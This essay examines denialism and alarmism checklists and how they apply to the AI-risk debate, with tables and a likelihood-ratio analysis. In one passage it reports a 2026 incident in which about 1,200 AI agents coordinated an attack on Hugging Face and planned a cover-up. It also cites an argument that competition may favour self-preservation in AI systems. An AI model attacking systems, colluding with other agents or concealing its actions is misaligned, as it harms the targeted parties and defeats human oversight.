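# Denialism and Alarmism Checklists in the Dispute over AI Risk

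## The two checklists and the dispute over AI risk

Denialism is using rhetorical tactics to keep up the appearance of debate where scientists agree. Alarmism is presenting a danger as more certain, urgent or large than the evidence supports. To help people who cannot judge the science themselves, scientists and campaigners have drawn up checklists of warning signs for both, such as cherry-picking for denialism and apocalyptic certainty for alarmism.

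Both charges are now made in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. On 14 September 2026 the American magazine *The Nation* published David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). John Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) appeared four days later. The two writers had much the same warnings in mind.

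### How the denialism list arose

The denialism list started in consumer protection. In February 2007 the American lawyer Chris Jay Hoofnagle published *Denialists' Deck of Cards*, a humorous taxonomy of the rhetoric that libertarian policy groups used to resist reform. It contained five general tactics: conspiracy, selectivity, the fake expert, impossible expectations and metaphor. That April he and his brother Mark, a physiologist, opened a website called denialism blog. Their founding essay, *What is Denialism?*, kept four of the tactics and broadened metaphor to logical fallacies in general.

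Mark Hoofnagle wrote in the blog's opening posts (2007) that people resort to these tactics when they have few facts to set against a scientific consensus "or against overwhelming evidence to the contrary". He insisted that "denialism" referred to tactics, not politics, and told readers not to argue with cranks at all. He also predicted that a denialist, once labelled, would retort "you're the denialist" and invoke Galileo. He may well be right, but someone wrongly labelled would also object, so the objection alone doesn't show whether the label is correct.

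Two years later, Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee (2009) brought the idea into the academic literature with *Denialism*, a short article for public health scientists. They defined denialism as the use of rhetorical arguments "to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none", with the ultimate goal of "rejecting a proposition on which a scientific consensus exists". They cited the Hoofnagles' blog for the first half of this definition and Wikipedia for the second. The second half narrows the term by requiring consensus, whereas the Hoofnagles had accepted either consensus or overwhelming evidence. The difference matters for any subject on which experts still disagree.

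Scholars normally respond to an opposing argument by testing it, but that works only if both parties look at the evidence as a whole, reject deliberate distortions and accept the principles of logic. Diethelm and McKee also argued that when one party refuses, scientists should shift the debate away from the subject and expose that party's tactics. The list therefore gives anyone who applies it a reason to stop answering the argument, and if they apply it wrongly, a sound objection can go unanswered.

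McKee and Diethelm (2010), in *How the growth of denialism undermines public health*, then added a sixth feature to the list, the manufacture of doubt. John Cook, who runs the climate website Skeptical Science, gave the original five their best-known form. Cook (2020) recounts in *A history of FLICC* that he wanted an acronym for them while preparing a workshop for young climate campaigners in 2013. He settled on FLICC: fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry-picking and conspiracy theories. An online course followed in 2015, and by 2020 Cook's table of techniques had 31 entries.

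Other writers have added tactics. *What Is Denialism?* (2024), a Leipzig University review of 50 publications, found eleven in the literature, including questioning scientists' personal motives and clinging to long-disproved evidence. It found no agreed definition of denialism. A longer list helps readers catch more bad arguments, but it also makes it easier for a hostile reader to find a listed tactic in a good argument.

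### The warning signs and their original cases

Diethelm and McKee define fake experts as people who purport to be experts but whose views are "entirely inconsistent with established knowledge". In the 1980s a Philip Morris executive devised a strategy to recruit scientists, known as Whitecoats, to counter the evidence on second-hand smoke. Law firms directed the work, largely through front organisations that concealed their links with the industry. Cook instead defines the sign as presenting an unqualified person or institution as a credible source. A qualified specialist whose views contradict established knowledge would therefore be a fake expert under Diethelm and McKee's definition but not under Cook's. Mark Hoofnagle included Richard Lindzen among his examples of fake experts, but in Skeptical Science's *The 5 characteristics of scientific denialism*, Cook classified a later Lindzen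 paper on the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide as cherry-picking.

Cherry-picking, or selectivity, means drawing on isolated papers that challenge the consensus, or attacking the weakest papers that support it to discredit the whole field. In 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published a paper that found no added risk of heart disease or lung cancer among people exposed to secondhand smoke. Critics showed that it had major flaws, including a failure to report competing interests. Japan Tobacco International was still quoting the paper at the end of 2008.

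Impossible expectations are demands for proof that research cannot deliver. In the early 1990s Philip Morris promoted a code called Good Epidemiological Practice, under which an odds ratio of 2 or less would be too weak as evidence of causation. An odds ratio compares the odds of disease among exposed and unexposed people, so 1 means no difference and 2 means doubled odds. According to McKee and Diethelm, studies of passive smoking typically find a relative risk, a related measure, of 1.3 to 1.6. Under the code, those studies would have been rejected no matter how many there were or how well they were done. Mark Hoofnagle treated moving the goalposts as a closely related tactic, in which the critic names a standard, sees scientists meet it, and then names a higher one.

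In this setting, a conspiracy theory attributes scientific agreement to secret collusion rather than independent study. A 1983 internal Philip Morris report described research on smoking as the product of an "anti-smoking industry", a cartel that manufactured evidence. Diethelm and McKee call this variant inversionism because the accusers attribute their own conduct to their opponents. Diethelm and McKee concede that real conspiracies occur, and the Whitecoats scheme, with its concealed links, is an example.

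The loosest item, logical fallacies, covers red herrings, straw men (misstated versions of an opponent's view), false analogies and the excluded middle, in which the arguer allows only two extremes. Defenders of tobacco used the excluded middle when they argued that passive smoking must cause either all the diseases on a list or none, and so treated doubt about breast cancer as grounds for rejecting every other link.

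The sixth sign, the manufacture of doubt, is treating any scientific disagreement, real or imagined, as evidence that the entire topic is unsettled and action is premature. In 1998, the American Petroleum Institute developed a plan that closely fits this description. The institute wanted to recruit scientists to help persuade journalists, politicians and the public that global warming was "too uncertain to justify controls on greenhouse gases".

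### Denial, scepticism and alarm

McKee and Diethelm, who spread the list, knew that others could misuse it and warned against confusing denialism with genuine scepticism, which they considered essential to scientific progress. As an example of loose use, they cited the British government of the day, which was calling critics of its economic policy "deficit deniers", although those critics included distinguished economists and several Nobel laureates. They wrote that sceptics change their minds when they meet new evidence and deniers do not. This distinction is reasonable, but nobody can apply it to a single article or interview, because it depends on what the speaker does later. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Subterranean War on Science* uses a criterion that is easier to check, since it does not count publishing a dissenting view in the peer-reviewed literature as denial.

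McKee and Diethelm also acknowledged at the end of their article that scientific reviewers find real or imagined flaws in papers whose message they dislike and overlook real errors in papers they agree with. This selectivity occurs in ordinary science, among people who want to get the answer right.

Writers on technopanics, meaning public fears of a new technology out of proportion to its danger, have offered checklists for alarmism, but none has become as standard a reference as the Hoofnagles' five tactics. Critics more often point to past predictions that failed. Mueller compares the claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade to older prophecies, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war". The comparison is loose because Morgenthau described the disaster as unavoidable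 rather than as a 10 per cent risk.

The definition of alarmism is also hard to apply to AI. To show that a warning exceeds the evidence, a critic must first say how much danger the evidence supports. The parties disagree about that, just as they disagree about whether there is a consensus to deny.

### The sides in the dispute over AI

Risk proponents hold that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, including human extinction. Their argument starts from the pace of improvement. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that each generation of models has been more capable than the last, and that there is no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. Proponents also argue that developers do not know how to control AI that surpasses human ability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at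 the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Alexander puts it at between one in five and one in three, but gives no date.

People outside the AI companies hold such views too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Risk proponents also point to events. Futrelle recounts that in the summer of 2026 some 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated an attack on the technology company Hugging Face and planned a cover-up on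 message boards they had built for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Risk sceptics, who doubt that catastrophe is a serious prospect, fall into two main groups. Optimists expect AI to remain manageable, or think the fear rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. The best known is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In an earlier letter, which Alexander quotes, Pinker argued that intelligence is not a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He held that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that the models that translate best also tend to write and forecast best,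 as one would expect if a general ability were rising. The dismissal has been blunter in politics. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). The reporter Dan Gearino connected the two dismissals in *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (2026).

Present-harm critics doubt the catastrophe for another reason. They think talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI does now and flatters the companies that sell it. Richard Seymour makes that case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for imposing the story of extinction on everyone else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill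 all humans*, contends that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he disputes the inference that a superintelligent machine, even a hostile one, would kill every human being. Their quarrel with risk proponents is some years old. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a research community that had split by 2023 into an "AI-Ethics" camp, concerned with immediate impacts, and an "AI-Safety" camp, concerned with existential threats, although their worries partly overlapped.

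The two kinds of sceptic often share little beyond their doubt about extinction. Marcus writes that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove one of the worst things humanity has ever done, which no optimist about AI would say. Trump described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported, and that accusation applies to people who want limits because of present harms as well as to those who fear extinction. A single label such as "AI risk denier" covers people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. A critic of present harms can even be accused of both denialism about extinction and alarmism about those harms.

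Much of the disagreement may be honest. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that the two groups differed mainly in their forecasts and their accounts of cause and effect, and much less in their morals. The analysis covered only what speakers said in public, which may differ from their private reasons, so it cannot rule out bad faith. It does show that people can reach opposite views of AI risk without using tricks.

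Using one of these tactics also doesn't prove someone wrong. Mark Hoofnagle wrote in the *Guardian* in 2009, in a piece reproduced in Richard Wilson (2009), *Mark Hoofnagle on climate change denial*, that spotting the five tactics "doesn't guarantee an argument is incorrect", because people can argue badly for true things. He still thought the tactics should put a listener on guard, which is sound advice only if they are more common in bad arguments than in good ones. Anyone applying either list to the AI dispute therefore needs to find out whether each sign appears more often in bad reasoning than in honest disagreement.

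## Versions of the lists written for AI

Writers on both sides of the dispute have drawn up lists for AI. Lists aimed at risk sceptics mostly catalogue objections and the reasons people hold them, while those aimed at risk proponents mostly describe an overheated style or the course of earlier scares. Neither kind follows the tobacco and climate lists very closely.

### Lists aimed at risk sceptics

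Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, used the phrase "AI risk denier" in a 2015 paper. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", a definition adapted from descriptions of climate denial, for which it cites Wikipedia. Denial can also be implicit, when people accept the science but fail to act on it. By that standard, an engineer who believes AI may kill everyone but continues to build it is a denier.

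The word "unwarranted" creates the same difficulty as the definition of alarmism, because the two sides disagree about how much doubt the evidence warrants. Yampolskiy partly admits this. He considers it "pure denialism" to deny the risk from existing systems, but accepts that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about the risk from future superintelligent ones. He writes that the evidence about future systems is weaker, and that nobody can test the safety of a system that doesn't exist.

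This is a large concession, because most of the argument about catastrophe concerns future systems. Marcus counts as a sceptic because his doubts are about extinction, and critics who focus on present harms are very far from denial.

Yampolskiy doesn't apply the distinction consistently. He also describes deniers as an extreme faction that rejects any concern about AI, but his next example is a 2009 panel of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers. The panel's doubts were about the future. It was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent successors, and of a large-scale loss of human control. The panel also reviewed research on guiding the behaviour of autonomous systems, which suggests its members had some concerns.

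Yampolskiy then sorts sceptics into six types:

- non-experts, among whom he counts "professional atheists", web developers and psychologists
- "wrong experts", who know AI but not AI safety
- professional sceptics, such as Michael Shermer of *Skeptic* magazine
- people who haven't read the literature
- people who have met only weak versions of the argument, or who refute one route to disaster and consider the matter closed
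- people with a conflict of interest or a cognitive bias, such as the tendency to think misfortune will strike somebody else

Yampolskiy calls sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings", but every type on the list is an explanation of why they are wrong. The list has no type for a researcher who has read the best work, has nothing to gain and still finds the argument weak. He thinks such people must be rare, since he writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

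His catalogue of objections is longer, with more than thirty entries in six classes. Objections about priorities include the claim that superintelligence is centuries away, to which he replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop. The largest class, technical objections, includes the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. He replies to the second claim that nobody can simply switch off computer viruses, which he considers already a crude form of malevolent AI.

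Objections to safety research include the view that it can't begin until there is a superintelligent system to experiment on. Ethical objections hold that a superintelligence would be benevolent, or that smarter beings ought to replace us. The objections he calls biased include the complaint that safety researchers don't write code, the fear that talk of danger will cost the field its funding, and the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried. He replies to the last of these that facts aren't subject to a vote, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of denial based on consensus. The miscellaneous class includes the hope that regulation will prevent any problem.

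Nearly all of these entries are positions, whereas the Hoofnagles' list consists of ways of arguing. A reader can catch a writer quoting one favourable study out of fifty without knowing who is right, but a position on a list of objections may be correct. Yampolskiy writes "This may be true" about one entry, the claim that there is no obvious path from current AI to human-level AI. Another entry, that AI can't be safe, draws on his own papers about the limits of containing and verifying AI systems.

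He does suggest a procedure that could clear a sceptic. Because safety researchers have biases too, he proposes "impartial juries of non-peers", scientists from outside the field whose only job would be to weigh the evidence for a particular claim. This would take the verdict away from both parties, which is more than most of the other lists offer. But he doesn't say who would choose the jurors or what standard of evidence they would use, and they would lack the same training he criticises other outsiders for lacking.

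A later, longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the idea that AI is dangerous, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. It also describes denialists as people who think the benefits of AI far outweigh any risks. However, someone can take the risks seriously and still reach that conclusion through an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits.

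The survey groups the arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". This scheme presupposes that each objection is an error, and it can leave a good one unanswered. Shermer had argued that every doomsday scenario depends on a long chain of events, and that the catastrophe doesn't happen if any link fails. The survey replies that this is incorrect because AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. But Shermer was talking about the chain of events leading to an apocalypse. Yampolskiy's earlier paper gives the better answer that many different routes lead to a dangerous AI, so breaking one chain leaves the others intact.

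The survey is more careful about motives. Although its introduction promises to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, the survey later says its authors cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offers a shorter scheme in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. Russell observes that technical audiences respond to AI risk in one of three ways. Some deny that the problem is real. Some deflect, accepting that it is real but arguing that people shouldn't try to solve it because it is unsolvable, less important than other things or best not mentioned. Others propose an instant solution, such as putting the AI in a box or merging with it.

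Almost anyone who rejects a call to work on a problem thinks that it isn't real, isn't worth the effort or is easily solved, so placing an argument in one of these three categories doesn't show whether it is good. Russell seems to recognise this, since he allows that some reasons for denial are "more substantial" than wishful thinking and that some instant solutions come close to the true nature of the problem.

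His criticism is stronger when he turns to what he calls "instantly regrettable remarks", statements by AI researchers that he expects them to retract on reflection. One is that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. That reasoning would rule out anything that has never happened before, a flaw readers can see without holding any view about AI.

### Denying danger and denying ability

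The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, uses "AI denialism" in a different sense in *The rise of AI denialism* (2025), written for the website Big Think. He applies the term to the belief that AI progress is stalling, that its output is "slop" and that the boom is another technology bubble. He suggests that society is entering the first stage of grief, denial, because people fear losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines.

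This is capability denial, a refusal to accept what AI systems can do, which is separate from denying that they are dangerous. An optimist may think AI is enormously capable and quite safe, while a critic of its present harms may think it is harmful partly because it is unreliable. The two denials are connected in one way, since a system that can do very little can't take over the world. Rosenberg makes a similar connection on the podcast Education Futures, where he argues that society is regulating past risks and ignoring future ones, as it did with social media.

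In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters, the lawyer Richard Stevens replies that Rosenberg names no denier. Rosenberg attributes phrases such as "AI slop" to unnamed pundits, and the one article he links to quotes an OpenAI co-founder who admitted problems with a new version of ChatGPT. Stevens also points out that Rosenberg shifts midway from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, a psychological reaction to discomfort, and evidence of denial doesn't show that anyone has rejected a fact.

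Both criticisms are fair. Without the critics' names, readers can't check whether they said what Rosenberg attributes to them. As examples of denialism, Stevens gives "AI doesn't exist", "LLMs are fake; nobody uses them" and "AI systems never improve". (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Hardly anyone says such things, so by his test almost nobody would be a denialist, not even people who are badly wrong about what current systems can do.

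Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Yampolskiy lists people who doubt evolution among those more likely to doubt AI risk. Stevens's affiliation may put some readers off, but it doesn't affect whether Rosenberg's article contains a name.

Some accusers cite specific people. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, which distinguishes disliking AI from ignoring it, discusses a published speech by the writer Cory Doctorow. *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, names Jia Tolentino of *The New Yorker*, who admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. Mounk describes three forms of denialism in the press, and the label fits some much better than others.

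- "AI is incompetent." Mounk considers this plainly wrong, as anyone who uses the systems can find out. The label fits best here, because the claim is about the present and a reader can test it.
- "AI is just a stochastic parrot." The phrase, from an influential 2021 paper, means that a language model repeats human language using the statistics of which words go together. Mounk accepts that the models work by prediction, and objects to the inference that their abilities are therefore unreal or unimportant. Here he is disputing what follows from a fact that both sides accept.
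- "AI won't have that much impact, anyway." Mounk concedes that neither wholesale disruption of office work nor the promised gains in productivity had appeared when he wrote. He expects both because firms need time to reorganise around a new technology. That may well be right, but an economist who expects less is making a rival forecast and has not denied a fact.

None of the three is about danger. Mounk writes that AI, put to bad use, could "make obsolete the human race", but he would presumably not call someone a denialist for expecting AI to bring only abundance.

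The writer Freddie deBoer answers in *The Rage of the AI Guy* by attributing belief in AI to self-importance. He argues that consciousness makes people feel like the protagonists of reality, so they find it hard not to believe that they live in a special time, and he cites Mounk's essay as an example. His explanation and Rosenberg's, which attributes doubt about AI to fear, may both be partly right about people, but neither helps to establish what an AI system can do.

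### Lists aimed at risk proponents

Yampolskiy recommends *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) for an overview of threat inflation, meaning the exaggeration of dangers. Adam Thierer is a policy analyst who has become one of the main critics of alarm about AI, but this paper is mainly about child safety, privacy and security on the internet. He defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to the emergence or use of media or technologies, "especially by the young".

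The definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so intense concern about a real danger would also meet it. Excess is part of threat inflation, the device he considers most crucial to technopanics. He borrows two political scientists' definition of threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify".

Thierer also gives a template for spotting appeals to fear, taken from Douglas Walton's work on argumentation. Its premises are that you fear a situation and that a certain action will bring it about, and its conclusion is that you should not take that action. Thierer treats such arguments as logical fallacies or as resting on myths. Many warnings about superintelligence fit the template, but so does the advice that people should not smoke because smoking causes lung cancer. Whether such a warning is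 good depends on whether its premises are true.

His method for analysing such arguments does examine their premises. He takes the claim that violent video games make children violent and asks whether there is solid evidence for a link, whether something else could explain the behaviour, whether all children react alike, and whether a milder remedy than a ban exists. The questions about evidence and milder remedies apply easily to AI. The other two are better suited to harms with many past cases to compare, which human extinction lacks.

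Thierer accepts that there is sometimes "something to these fears", and he ends with a four-step framework for judging a technology's risks. Someone accused of alarmism could use it to show that their concern is justified. The person raising the alarm must first define the problem, which includes showing actual harm or a market failure. Policymakers then weigh the costs of acting, consider less restrictive approaches and, if they still regulate, check the results regularly.

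Thierer prefers to let people experiment and learn from their mistakes, a position known as "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes it as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. This is sensible for ordinary risks and works well as long as people can recover from the mistakes. But risk proponents warn of a disaster that nobody could demonstrate beforehand or study afterwards, and whether people could recover from a mistake with superintelligence is part of the dispute.

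Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied these ideas to AI. They quote Thierer's definition of a technopanic but stop before "especially by the young", which makes it broad enough for fears about extinction. They then give four "telltale signs" that a piece of writing shows the technopanic mentality:

- quasi-religious rhetoric about godlike technology or approaching end times
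- repeated allusions to dystopian fiction such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings to stop the machines
- calls for sweeping regulation, possibly with widespread surveillance, military intervention or global control
- a tendency to ignore the trade-offs and downsides of such rhetoric and remedies

Several of their examples fit. The columnist Peggy Noonan compared developing AI to biting the apple in Eden. Michael Cuenco, an editor at *American Affairs*, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", named after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the view that AI is dangerous, wanted governments to shut down all large AI training runs and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

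The passage from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, fits much less well. He argues that competition "may select for undesirable traits" in AI systems and will "likely" favour self-preservation, and that people have incentives to give these systems more and more power. The passage appears among the "notable examples of extreme rhetoric", although in it he hedges most of his claims and does not mention religion or film or demand regulation.

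The sign about trade-offs also doesn't fit some of the people it was meant to describe. Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Readers may find that appalling, but he acknowledges the trade-off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues criticise for proposing mass surveillance, admitted that the idea brings "huge problems and risks". Anyone who sincerely believed that a technology might kill everyone would probably ask for sweeping regulation, whether or not the belief was well founded.

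The three writers do say that the label "technopanic" doesn't mean a technology is harmless, and that many critics have raised concerns in a "levelheaded fashion". Their only test for recognising those critics is the absence of fear appeals and threat inflation. They also advise policymakers to act on actual harms, not hypothetical ones, which would rule out acting on even a levelheaded warning about extinction.

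Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, had already written about the subject in "The AI Doomers' Playbook", an April 2023 article for the website Techdirt. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite it when they describe how alarming headlines spread from British tabloids to *The New York Times*. They also reprint her list of seven failings in media coverage of AI, which form the acronym "AI PANIC" and include pack journalism, describing AI as if it were human, and presenting science fiction as credible prediction.

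This list is the most even-handed of those against alarmism, because it covers exaggerated praise of AI as well as exaggerated warnings. It is fairly easy to apply to a single article. A reader can check, for example, whether a headline states as fact something that the text only raises as a possibility.

*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects more narrowly to people who take a one-sided view of complex issues to benefit their own organisations, such as big AI companies that call AI dangerous to block open-source competitors. Someone with nothing to gain could be cleared of the charge, but only if outsiders could check that person's interests.

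In May 2023, Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, described a "tech panic cycle" in which fears about a new technology rise, peak and then decline as the public becomes familiar with the technology and its benefits. They say that news media compete to make the most outlandish claims while fear is rising, and they urge policymakers to recognise when they are in the midst of a panic. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reproduce this account.

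Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite Monmouth University polls in which the share of Americans worried that AI might threaten humanity's existence rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 56 per cent in 2023. The rise fits the upward part of a panic cycle, but it would also fit a public that had noticed AI becoming much more capable over those eight years. The cycle doesn't allow for a fear that turns out to be justified. A later decline in worry wouldn't show which explanation was right, since people also get used to dangers that are still there.

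Another argument compares AI warnings with warnings about the climate. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, an Issues & Insights editorial of 11 September 2026, opens with three quotations. In 1970 Paul Ehrlich predicts mass starvation, in 2018 Greta Thunberg warns about fossil fuels, and in 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, says that "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade".

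The editorial then gives a fuller version of Coxon's post, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could" do so. The opening quotation turns this report of other people's belief into a flat assertion and changes "could" to "can", which makes Coxon sound more like Ehrlich.

On the same day, Eric Worrall made a more specific case in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (2026), on the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That. The title plays on *Merchants of Doubt*, a well-known book about campaigns against the science on tobacco and climate. Worrall argues that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday", which is a proper objection because it concerns how much one kind of evidence can show.

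Readers will find the climate comparison more or less persuasive depending on what they already think about climate change. The editorial argues that climate warnings were false alarms, so warnings about AI probably are too. Yampolskiy makes the same comparison but argues that climate denial caused dangerous delays and that AI risk denial could do the same.

### The lists side by side

Many entries on one side have a close counterpart on the other.

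| Subject | Warning sign in a risk sceptic | Warning sign in a risk proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Has no training in AI safety, even if expert in AI (Yampolskiy) | Has no expertise in AI, though the press says otherwise (Weiss-Blatt and colleagues) |
| Interests | Has a career or stock options that depend on unobstructed AI (Yampolskiy) | Gains funding or publicity from fear (Weiss-Blatt and colleagues) |
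| Psychology | Grieves over lost "cognitive supremacy" (Rosenberg) | Wants to live in a special time (deBoer) |
| Science fiction | Dismisses warnings because they recall *The Terminator* (Yampolskiy) | Frames warnings with *The Terminator* (Weiss-Blatt and colleagues) |
| Certainty | Declares superintelligence impossible (Yampolskiy) | Makes sweeping predictions with absolute certainty (Weiss-Blatt and colleagues) |
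| History | Argues that it has never happened, so it never will (Russell) | Repeats a kind of prediction that has failed before (Issues & Insights) |
| Priorities | Sets the danger aside because other things matter more (Russell) | Ignores the costs of extreme remedies (Weiss-Blatt and colleagues) |
| Remedies | Offers an instant solution (Russell) | Demands sweeping controls (Weiss-Blatt and colleagues) |

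The rows on expertise, interests and psychology are about the speaker, so a critic can fill them in without reading the argument. The rows on certainty and history are more useful because a reader can check them against what someone wrote. Cherry-picking, which is central to the tobacco and climate lists, barely appears in the AI versions. The nearest entry is Yampolskiy's complaint about people who refute one route to disaster and stop there.

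The lists also differ in who stands behind them and in whether an accused person has any way to answer the charge.

| List | Author's institution and its money | What could clear the accused |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | University of Louisville, a public university | A jury of scientists from outside the field |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | An independent researcher and the University of Louisville | Admitting some danger makes a denialist a sceptic, but the objections still count as mistakes |
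| Russell | University of California, Berkeley, where the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has funded his centre | No set test; he takes some objections seriously on their merits |
| Rosenberg | Unanimous AI, a company that he runs | Nothing stated |
| Mounk | His own publication, which sells subscriptions | Trying the systems settles claims of incompetence, but not forecasts |
| Thierer | Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which relies on private donors, among them Charles Koch's foundation | Evidence of harm, then a comparison of costs and remedies |
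| Weiss-Blatt and colleagues | An independent researcher and two think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute | A "levelheaded" manner, which they don't define |
| Grady and Castro | Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that technology companies help to fund | Nothing in the cycle itself |
| Issues & Insights | The editorial board of an opinion website | Nothing stated |

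People on both sides have something to gain, but they are not equally open about it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues print a table of who funded the organisations behind two open letters on AI risk, including a cryptocurrency donation of $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin to the Future of Life Institute. They give their own job titles and affiliations but name no funders. Yampolskiy declares two conflicts of interest. He would benefit if AI safety research flourished and, as a human being, he would benefit from not being exterminated.

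## When a warning sign is diagnostic

A reader can check whether a warning sign is more common in bad reasoning than in honest disagreement with the same measures doctors use to judge symptoms and laboratory tests.

### What one sign is worth

A test's sensitivity is the share of bad cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of good cases it clears. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad. The likelihood ratio of a sign is how often it appears in bad cases divided by how often it appears in good ones. If the ratio is 1, the sign is equally common in both, so finding it doesn't change the probability that a case is bad.

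The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a sign such as cherry-picking appears in 80 per cent of articles that spread manufactured doubt, meaning doubt that someone has funded or organised to delay regulation. Suppose that it also appears in 40 per cent of articles by honest dissenters. Its sensitivity is then 80 per cent, its specificity is 60 per cent and its likelihood ratio is 2. If 20 per cent of dissenting articles are manufactured, 1,000 of them would divide up like this:

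| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured doubt | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest dissent | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| All dissent | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

Of the 480 articles with the sign, 160 are manufactured. Seeing the sign therefore raises the probability of manufactured doubt from 20 to 33 per cent, but the article is still twice as likely to be honest as manufactured. If the sign is absent, the probability of manufactured doubt falls to about 8 per cent.

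Odds give the same answer more quickly. The odds of manufactured doubt start at 1 to 4, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 makes them 2 to 4, or one chance in three.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. A reader who thinks that half of all dissent is manufactured would move from 50 to 67 per cent after seeing the same sign, while one who thinks the share is 5 per cent would only reach about 10 per cent. Two people can therefore agree completely on how strong a sign is as evidence and still disagree about the article in front of them. Both are estimating whether the doubt is manufactured, which is a separate question from whether it is mistaken, since honest dissenters are often wrong and paid ones may occasionally be right.

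The result also depends on the scorer. Someone who finds the sign in every opponent's text will find it in all the manufactured articles and all the honest ones. That scorer has perfect sensitivity, zero specificity and a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 20 per cent. The neurologist Steven Novella describes how this can happen in *Features of Denialism* (2014). People tend to use themselves as the standard, he writes, so they see anyone more sceptical as a denier and anyone less sceptical as a true believer.

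Some of the warning signs written for AI probably have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even with a fair scorer. For example, any sincere believer in the danger would call for sweeping regulation. Concealed funding is a more promising sign, because an honest dissenter has less reason to hide who is paying.

### Several signs at once

Most people who use a checklist look for several signs. If five signs each have a ratio of 2 and are independent, their ratios multiply to 32. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 8:1, a probability of 89 per cent. Signs are independent if, among manufactured articles and among honest ones, the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the others. If the five signs always occur together, the other four add no evidence to the first, and the probability stays at the 33 per cent given by one sign.

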